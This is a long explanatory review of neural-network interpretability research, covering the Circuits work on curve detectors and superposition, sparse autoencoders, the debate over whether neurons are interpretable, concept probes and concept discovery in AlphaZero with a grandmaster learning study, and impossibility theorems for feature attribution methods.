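TCAV and its successors measure how a network's output responds to a concept, but not how the network detects the concept or combines it with others. Chris Olah began working on that problem in 2018, while at Google Brain, by trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights. By 2019 he had moved to OpenAI, where he and his colleagues wrote the Circuits articles that Distill published in 2020 and 2021. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and continued the research there.

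### Three claims about networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, introduced the approach with three claims, which they called speculative:

- **Features:** networks consist of features that people can understand, such as a detector for curves or floppy ears. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, and often to a single neuron.
- **Circuits:** the weights between features form circuits, and people can read these as algorithms.
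- **Universality:** similar features and circuits form in different networks.

A feature here is something inside the network, not an input such as a pixel. Most of the evidence came from GoogLeNet, which the articles call InceptionV1. The case for universality was the weakest, and Olah and colleagues described it as anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features in several image networks, including some trained on different photographs, but had not compared whole circuits. If universality is false, researchers may have to start again with each new network.

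### Reading a curve detector from its weights

An early layer of GoogLeNet contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues first tested these neurons by observing what activated them. Feature visualization produced curves, and the photographs that activated the neurons most also contained curves. Drawn curves activated each neuron only near its expected orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation faded as the next neuron's rose.

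They then examined the weights and found that each curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each pair of neurons is connected by a 5 by 5 grid of weights. Where the two neurons have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at each point along its preferred shape. The weights from simpler detectors with the opposite orientation are negative.

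A simplified version has three points along the curve. At each point, the matching simple detector has a weight of 1 and the opposite detector has a weight of −1.

| Input | Matching detectors | Opposite detectors | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at the preferred orientation | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Straight line | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
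| Curve at the opposite orientation | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | −3 | 0 |

The negative weights explain why a straight line, which slightly activates both kinds of simple detector, does not activate the curve detector.

As a final test, the researchers set all the weights of a new set of curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. The new detectors behaved much like the originals. A TCAV score could not support such a demanding test, because knowing that stripes raise the zebra logit is not enough to build a zebra detector. But curve detectors are a fairly easy case because they are close to the input, and even here the researchers did not understand many of the smaller weights.

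They also described a more complex circuit, which detects dog heads. Over three layers, one group of neurons detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. A simpler network could have ignored the positions of the eyes and snout.

Other neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. A TCAV user would be unlikely to think of this concept and collect examples of it.

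### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some neurons were harder to describe because they responded to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called these neurons polysemantic. One in GoogLeNet responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections.

One neuron in the network detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The researchers expected it to connect to another car detector in the next layer, but it connected instead to several neurons that seemed to detect mainly dogs. They concluded that the network stored "car" as a combination of neurons it also used for other purposes, and called this superposition.

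Superposition could let a network represent more features than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network with 1,000 neurons, which could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles.

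Suppose a network stores three features in two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For each feature, a later neuron takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the stored vector is (1, 0), the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the neurons correctly output 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the neurons output about 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs.

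Language models seemed to have the same problem. Anthropic's 2023 summary of its research, reposted by Slashdot, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anthropic and other groups therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate a layer's activation vector a as

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

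The learned dictionary usually has many more directions, d, than the layer has neurons. Training minimizes the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients f, so most coefficients are zero for any one input. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. To find a concept activation vector, they instead start with a labelled set of examples and use it to find a direction.

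SAEs lose some of the information in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's approximation typically made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAE features are also awkward for tracing circuits. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the resulting circuits can be too large to study. They proposed transcoders, which approximate what a whole block of neurons computes instead of the activations at one point.

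### Does the network use stripes to recognize zebras?

To test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras, a TCAV user would calculate the zebra class's score for "striped". A circuits researcher would start from the neurons with large weights to the zebra logit, work out what each one detects and trace its inputs back through earlier layers. If a neuron detected stripes, the researcher could change its weights and check whether the predictions changed as expected.

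The two methods can answer different questions even when both work perfectly. Suppose one neuron, s, detects stripes and another, h, detects the shape of a horse, and both output 1 for every zebra photograph. The first network below adds their outputs, while the second requires both to be active.

| | Network 1: s + h | Network 2: ReLU(s + h − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for a zebra (s = 1, h = 1) | 2 | 1 |
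| Gradient for a zebra | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| TCAV score for stripes | 1 | 1 |
| Logit for a striped sofa (s = 1, h = 0) | 1 | 0 |

TCAV gives both networks the same score because they respond the same way to a small change in a zebra photograph. The weights and biases show that only the first network would count a striped sofa as partial evidence for a zebra.

| | Concept methods such as TCAV | Circuits research |
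|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A concept that a person chooses | The network's neurons or directions, labelled afterwards |
| Unit of analysis | A direction in one layer | Features in several layers and the weights between them |
| Main evidence | How the output responds across many inputs | Whether weights, activations and the effects of edits agree |
| Cost | Tens or hundreds of examples per concept | Thousands of hours for part of one image network in 2020 |
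| Typical failure | The direction also represents a correlated concept | The account omits small weights or covers too little of the network |
| Intended reader | Doctors, auditors and other users | Researchers and developers |

Concept methods are more useful than circuit analysis when a person has a specific question. A doctor who wants to know whether a classifier responds to microaneurysms doesn't need an account of every layer, and may not be able to use one. The concept also doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron. Olah and colleagues accepted that explaining a small circuit is much less informative than explaining a model's overall behaviour, but they hoped to build up from small circuits to the whole model. Kim and other colleagues later argued more broadly against trying to map circuits exhaustively.

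Circuits research has the advantage when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, a complete account of the flawed X-ray classifiers would include the hospital tag whether or not anyone suspected it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model. No such account exists for any large model, so this advantage supports the goal more than current methods.

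The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to test explanations on the tasks they claim to help with. Olah and colleagues thought benchmarks and user studies often measured whether a method was useful rather than whether its claims about the network were true. They proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims that an experiment could disprove. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The two standards are compatible, and an explanation for a doctor should ideally meet both by being true of the network and simple enough to use.

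In practice, circuits research and concept-based interpretability have a lot in common. Both use feature visualization and test claims by changing activations or weights. They also usually assume that a concept corresponds to a linear direction, so criticism of that assumption applies equally to both.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested two parts of the hypothesis on language models. The first is that a direction represents one concept, so adding a longer vector in that direction should give more of the same concept. Hewitt found a direction that made a model perform one of four different tasks depending on the length of the vector added. The second is that directions combine by addition, so adding two vectors should produce both effects. Hewitt found two vectors that each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated third one.

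Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to behave this way, but argues that nobody has defined a "natural" direction in a way that excludes them. Many directions may still behave linearly, and linear probes often work well. But the experiments show that researchers cannot infer the effect of a large step from that of a small one, or the effect of two concepts together from the effect of each alone.

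### Does locating a fact help to change it?

A natural use for circuits research is editing a model, since knowing where it stores something should help people change it. Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun tested a version of this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues had introduced the year before to find where a language model stores a fact. For the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it works as follows:

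1. Run the model normally and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one layer. The more this raises the probability of "Paris", the more important that layer appears to be.

Hase and colleagues then edited the weights at different layers so that the model would give a new answer, such as "Rome". If causal tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where restoring the activations had the largest effect.

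They found almost no such relationship. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but some layers worked well for most facts, wherever tracing had located them. The researchers also tried erasing facts, amplifying them and making the model answer correctly despite the noise. Across these tasks and several editing methods, they predicted each edit's success from the layer alone, then from the layer and the tracing result together. Adding the tracing result increased R², the share of the variation explained, by at most 0.03. The increase was largest for answering correctly despite the noise, the task closest to causal tracing.

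Despite this result, causal tracing may still be right about where a model normally retrieves a fact. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override a fact retrieved in another. Causal tracing also finds only a location, whereas the analysis of curve detectors explained the algorithm. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of circuits research than of using tracing results to choose where to edit.

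Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) gave a more optimistic answer in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited the parts of a model that appeared to look up facts, instead of parts selected mainly for their effect on the output. Their edits held up better when they asked questions in other formats, and the model was harder to retrain on the old facts. The two studies used different measures of success. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it tested for removing hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead, so a model edited to give a new answer may still contain the old one.

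### Neurons or directions?

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the discoverers of the car circuit and then at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected its original explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He wrote that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car. Without such a neuron, there is little reason to think the network was storing a car feature there for later use. He added that the 2020 article showed only this one example and that, as far as he knew, nobody had published a second.

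In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues wrote that a neuron that responds to both cats and cars was not responding to anything the two had in common. According to the news site Newsroom America (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons gradually coming to detect related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

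He also blames GoogLeNet's design for its confusing late layers. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping the number of weights and the training photographs the same. The original design still produced confusing late layers when he retrained it, so the finding applies more to newer designs than to the network described in the Circuits articles.

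For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of another model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He warns that his figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

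Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then tested parts of the argument on a larger model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. They set the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations to zero for each input. This raised its error in predicting text (its loss) by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. Using descriptions of each neuron written by AI agents, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, much like asking people to distinguish the extremes of a channel's activations. The researchers also found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

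In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, though a neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

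Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. No single neuron contained the fact, but people could still read it because most of these neurons represented related concepts. Causal tracing cannot find a single location for a fact spread out in this way.

Neurons now look much more useful than researchers believed in 2023, but large models are still not easy to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or part of a word if each model's loss may rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. Tracing a complete circuit in a larger model would therefore involve explaining more neurons, even if each one were clear.

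Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference and the residual stream needs compression more. If this is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need probes or SAEs for the vectors that pass between layers.

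Several researchers were unconvinced that Cammarata's essay changes much, according to Newsroom America. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, a question that labelling individual neurons leaves open.

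Labelled examples would still be needed even if neurons were readable. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text, using the neurons' descriptions and the text that activated them most. The neurons usually did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

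## Chess concepts in AlphaZero, 2021–2025

Labelled examples are easy to produce in chess because conventional chess programs already contain formulas for concepts such as king safety. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used these formulas to look for human concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Four of the authors worked at DeepMind and three, including Been Kim, at Google Brain, so the two laboratories were collaborating on interpretability well over a year before they merged. The eighth author was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

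Most earlier evidence of human concepts inside networks came from networks trained on human data. An image classifier learns from labels that people chose, so it may pick up human concepts. AlphaZero trained without human games, which makes it a harder test of whether networks learn human concepts.

### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search explores lines of play, using the probabilities to choose which moves to follow and the estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to.

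AlphaZero's network starts with random weights. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the result of each game. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way. They studied the network without the search. Each of its 20 main layers has 256 channels on an 8 by 8 board, or 16,384 activations.

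### What, when and where

For this study, a concept is any formula that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers took formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 of their own. They applied them to positions from 100,000 human games, then trained linear probes to predict each concept's value c from a layer's activations a. The probe for a numerical concept minimizes

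average of (w · a + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|).

The second term penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Such a sparse probe can use only a small part of the layer, which reduces overfitting. The researchers scored the probes on 30,000 new positions by

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

If guessing the average gives a total squared error of 100 and the probe gives 25, r² is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

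They repeated this for every concept, layer and saved copy, and plotted each concept's scores on a grid of layers against training steps. One edge of these "what-when-where plots" shows how well a probe works on the raw position, and another shows how well it works on an untrained network. A rise away from those edges therefore comes from training, not just from the effect Alain and Bengio found, that even random layers can make a property easier to read.

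| Concept | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps onward |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises throughout the layers |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Peaks in an early layer of the trained network, then drops |
| Number of pawns on the same colour squares as a bishop | Low everywhere |

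Many concepts became much easier to read with a linear probe after about 32,000 training steps. Threats became harder to read in later layers, so examining only the last layer would miss them. This drop suggests that the network uses information about threats in earlier layers and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

The probe's largest errors for Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to look ahead slightly.

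The researchers predicted AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result from a weighted sum of concepts. When they used only the number of each type of piece, the weights approached the pieces' conventional values after about 128,000 training steps. Material became important early, while king safety and mobility gained most of their weight after 32,000 steps.

Kramnik reached similar conclusions before seeing these results, by studying 100 games between each pair of successive versions. He thought the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step one because it had a better grasp of material, and that later versions improved mainly in king safety. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games between the two, according to the journal version of the study, published under the same title (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022).

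AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. It began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and gradually narrowed its choices, whereas the earliest recorded players nearly always advanced the king's pawn and later generations tried more options. Training runs also differed. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to one reply for Black, and the other two strongly favoured a different reply that experts consider equally good.

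### Caveats about the probes

McGrath and colleagues warned in their preprint that, as with TCAV, a high score may come from something that usually accompanies the concept. Testing on new positions does not reveal this if the two still occur together.

The usual remedy is to change the concept and observe the effect, but this is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, which changes other concepts too. Researchers could alter the activations instead, but that might produce combinations that never occur in real positions.

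Low scores are ambiguous too. If a channel marks the square of any queen that the player can capture, a sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest, even though the network has all the information. A low score for "threats" could also mean that AlphaZero detects the threats but rates their seriousness differently from Stockfish. No value of r² definitely establishes that a concept is present.

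The study is therefore strong evidence that information about human concepts becomes easier to read as AlphaZero trains, but weak evidence that AlphaZero uses them to choose moves. Most scores stopped rising after about ten layers. The journal version concludes that the concepts describe mainly the early layers and that researchers would need new methods to understand the later ones. It ends with the question of whether people could learn something new from the network.

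### Searching for unfamiliar concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Lisa Schut, then a doctoral student at Oxford, did the work at Google DeepMind with five people who had worked on the earlier study, including Tomašev. In her thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) thanks hosts at both DeepMind and Google Brain.

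No one can label examples of an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to provide the contrast. For a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and others that it rejects. If a concept motivates the chosen plan, it should be more strongly present in the positions along the chosen line. The researchers therefore looked for a vector v that solves

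minimize Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · aₜ⁺ ≥ v · aₜ⁻ for every move t,

where aₜ⁺ and aₜ⁻ are a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines. Like fitting a linear probe, this is a convex problem, and minimizing the sum keeps most entries of v at zero.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and each line lasts two moves.

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
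| After two moves | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities, so suppose the program also requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher each time. The solution is then (0.5, 0), which gives weight only to the first neuron, the only one that is always more active in the chosen line.

A plan can also aim to prevent something, such as losing a piece, in which case the inequalities are reversed. The researchers skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line. These extra constraints leave fewer possible vectors and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

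To find advanced concepts, the researchers started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than grandmasters' games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer).

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

This search produces many vectors, some of which describe only a single position. To find out whether a vector represents something more general, Schut and colleagues collected other positions that satisfied its inequalities, which they called prototypes. They then tested whether a weaker network could learn from them:

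1. Choose as the student the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
2. Train the student to match the full version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
3. Test how often the two agree on the remaining prototypes.
4. Compare the result with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students trained on prototypes learned the concept faster than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played the test positions as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions than the other students did, so some of the benefit may come from the prototypes being good training material in general. Filtering out concepts that failed this teaching test removed 97.6% of them.

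To test for novelty, the researchers found the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games and in human games, both as represented in AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of human directions, whatever that number was. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction reproduces only the 0.6, leaving an error of 0.8, while AlphaZero's leaves an error of 0.6, so the concept passes. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

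An idea can be rare in human games and still be familiar to grandmasters, so the novelty score does not establish that an idea is new to them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any complex chess concept will resemble known ones, but argue that a familiar idea can be new in a particular kind of position.

### The grandmaster study

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. In the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) named the players, including Kramnik. Each player studied three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each test.

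In the first phase, the players looked for the best continuation in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

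| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The article gives the last gain as 6 points, but its own counts give 9. Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%.

One concept involves a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour weakens the position of Black's king, although it seems to waste time. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. White then has the better position, but would be losing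 if Black's pawn were not on h6.

In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards. Other comments described ideas as "clever", "something new" and "very complicated".

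Schut and colleagues wrote the description of this concept themselves, and they admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles have in common. They also built a graph of the vector's relationships with known concepts, which linked it to controlling space and recapturing pieces. These links fit the examples but do not define the concept.

### Did the players learn the concepts?

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small. Eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven that the reported figures imply. This is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker, and the calculation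 treats 13 results from four people as independent.

The final puzzles were new, so the players could not have succeeded just by memorizing positions. But the study had no separate control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style. After seeing a dozen of its answers, a grandmaster might start to look for quiet, surprising moves without learning any particular concept.

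Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players already look for non-obvious ideas and are probably less susceptible to such priming than weaker players. This is plausible, but the players initially missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves, so they had plenty of room to adjust to its style. A better test would also include puzzles for concepts the players had not studied. If scores rose equally on those, the players would have learned something more general. Schut and colleagues made this kind of comparison with student networks but not with people.

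The researchers defend the small number of participants by saying that very few people play at this level and that the study is only a proof of concept. They gave each player different concepts because they could not know in advance which ones people could learn. As a result, only one person tested each concept. They published the puzzles but not the players' individual answers, AlphaZero's code or its games, so other researchers cannot repeat the full analysis. They did not test whether the players went on to win more games.

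A post on the forum LessWrong, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, relates the method to research that finds directions in a model from contrasting pairs of examples. The post cites Collin Burns's argument that methods that need no human labels should also work on systems that surpass people. Chess is a favourable case, though, because AlphaZero's search provides the pairs by ranking lines of play, which an ordinary language model does not do.

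In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess network other than AlphaZero. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar decline for some concepts in AlphaZero. The deeper layers may contain concepts unknown to people, or they may encode familiar ones in a form that the detection methods miss.

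## Impossibility theorems for feature attribution, 2022–2026

Schut and colleagues could mark the grandmasters' solutions against AlphaZero's moves. Feature attribution has no such answer key, which is why integrated gradients was designed from axioms. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) instead asked how a model's output changes when a feature changes near a given input, a question that has a definite answer. They proved that integrated gradients, SHAP and any other method that satisfies two popular axioms can fail to answer it better than random guessing.

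Blair Bilodeau, a statistician at the University of Toronto, wrote the paper with Natasha Jaques, Been Kim and Pang Wei Koh, the first author of *Concept Bottleneck Models*. An earlier poster by Bilodeau and colleagues lists Kim at Google Brain. The journal version, published in January 2024 after Brain and DeepMind merged, lists her at Google DeepMind.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

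Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and a refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise that probability. The answer depends on the model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's own, which Bilodeau and colleagues call counterfactual model behaviour. The applicant sees only the attributions, so they need a rule for turning these into a yes or no, such as "yes if income has a positive attribution".

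Two probabilities describe how well a rule works. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the true answer is no. Both refer to the least favourable model, since the user does not know which model the bank has. Someone who ignores the attributions and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For any such guesser the two add up to 1, so an attribution method is informative only if it lifts the sum above 1. The main theorem rules this out for every method that is both complete and linear:

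specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models. Informally, the class must include models that behave differently near the input and can vary as needed between the input and the baseline. Neural networks with ReLUs easily meet this condition because they can represent piecewise linear functions.

The paper applies the result to two tasks. In algorithmic recourse, a person such as a loan applicant wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better prediction. In the spurious-feature task, a developer wants to know whether the model's output responds to a feature that should not matter, such as a watermark on a photograph.

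### Why the attributions cannot settle it

A model f with one feature illustrates the problem. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between those points. Each model below outputs 0 at the baseline, and its second slope continues slightly past x = 1.

| Model | Slope from 0 to 0.5 | Slope from 0.5 onward | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of a small increase in x |
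|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Raises the output |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 | Lowers the output |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | None |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 | Raises the output |

Model A is f(x) = x. Model B climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Integrated gradients averages B's slopes, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and multiplies by the distance of 1, so B receives the same attribution as A although their slopes at x = 1 are opposite. A rule that answers "yes, increasing x raises the output" with probability p when given an attribution of 1 must do so for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most p because of model A, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because of model B, so the two sum to at most 1, as the theorem states.

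Models C and D cause the same problem for spurious features. A developer may wrongly conclude from C's attribution of 1 that C responds to x near this input, or from D's attribution of 0 that D does not.

With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so the argument also needs linearity. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) spell out a closely related step in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. If a method is complete and gives zero to features that never affect the output, then for a model that depends on a single feature, it must credit that feature with the whole change in output from the baseline. Linearity extends this to sums. If a model adds a function of income to a function of age, the attribution to income is the income function's value at the applicant's income minus its value at the baseline. This difference contains no separate information about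 the function's slope at the applicant's income.

The example also shows how rich the model class must be. For model B to fall throughout a neighbourhood of width δ below x = 1, it must first rise to 1 + δ over a distance of 1 − δ, which requires a slope of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). That slope is 3 for δ = 0.5 and 19 for δ = 0.9. If the class contained only straight lines, an attribution of 1 would determine the slope exactly and the theorem would not hold.

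### Gradients and polynomials

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. At x = 1, the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which is the correct answer in both cases. The gradient measures the effect of very small steps, so it gives the right direction whenever the change is small enough and the derivative is not zero.

How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model, and the user usually does not know the limit. Suppose a model's output falls with slope −1 until x = 1.01 and then rises with slope 5. The gradient at x = 1 is −1, but increasing x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.44.

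In the earlier saturation example, the output levels off before the input, so the gradient at the input is zero, while integrated gradients gives 1. For someone asking whether a small change in the input would matter, zero is correct and 1 is misleading. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path from the baseline, so it captures how the output changed along that path but loses information about how the output behaves near the input.

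The effect does not require sharp bends. The polynomial 3x − 2x² also goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 1, where its slope is −1. The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) includes a result for polynomials in which the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The proof gives about 0.286 and assumes a baseline that averages zero. This result complements the main theorem, which considers only the least favourable models.

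### Tests on trained networks

The researchers also tested trained networks to see how often the bad cases occur, since the proof shows only that they exist. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular records and three of images, so that the results would not depend on a single training run. For each network, they worked out the true answers to the recourse and spurious-feature questions by changing the inputs, then checked how well the attributions predicted those answers.

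SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, and on the image datasets every other method tested did too. The image result fits the sharp fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues had found in pixel derivatives. If the derivatives change that quickly, even accurate ones are little help in predicting the effect of a change large enough to see.

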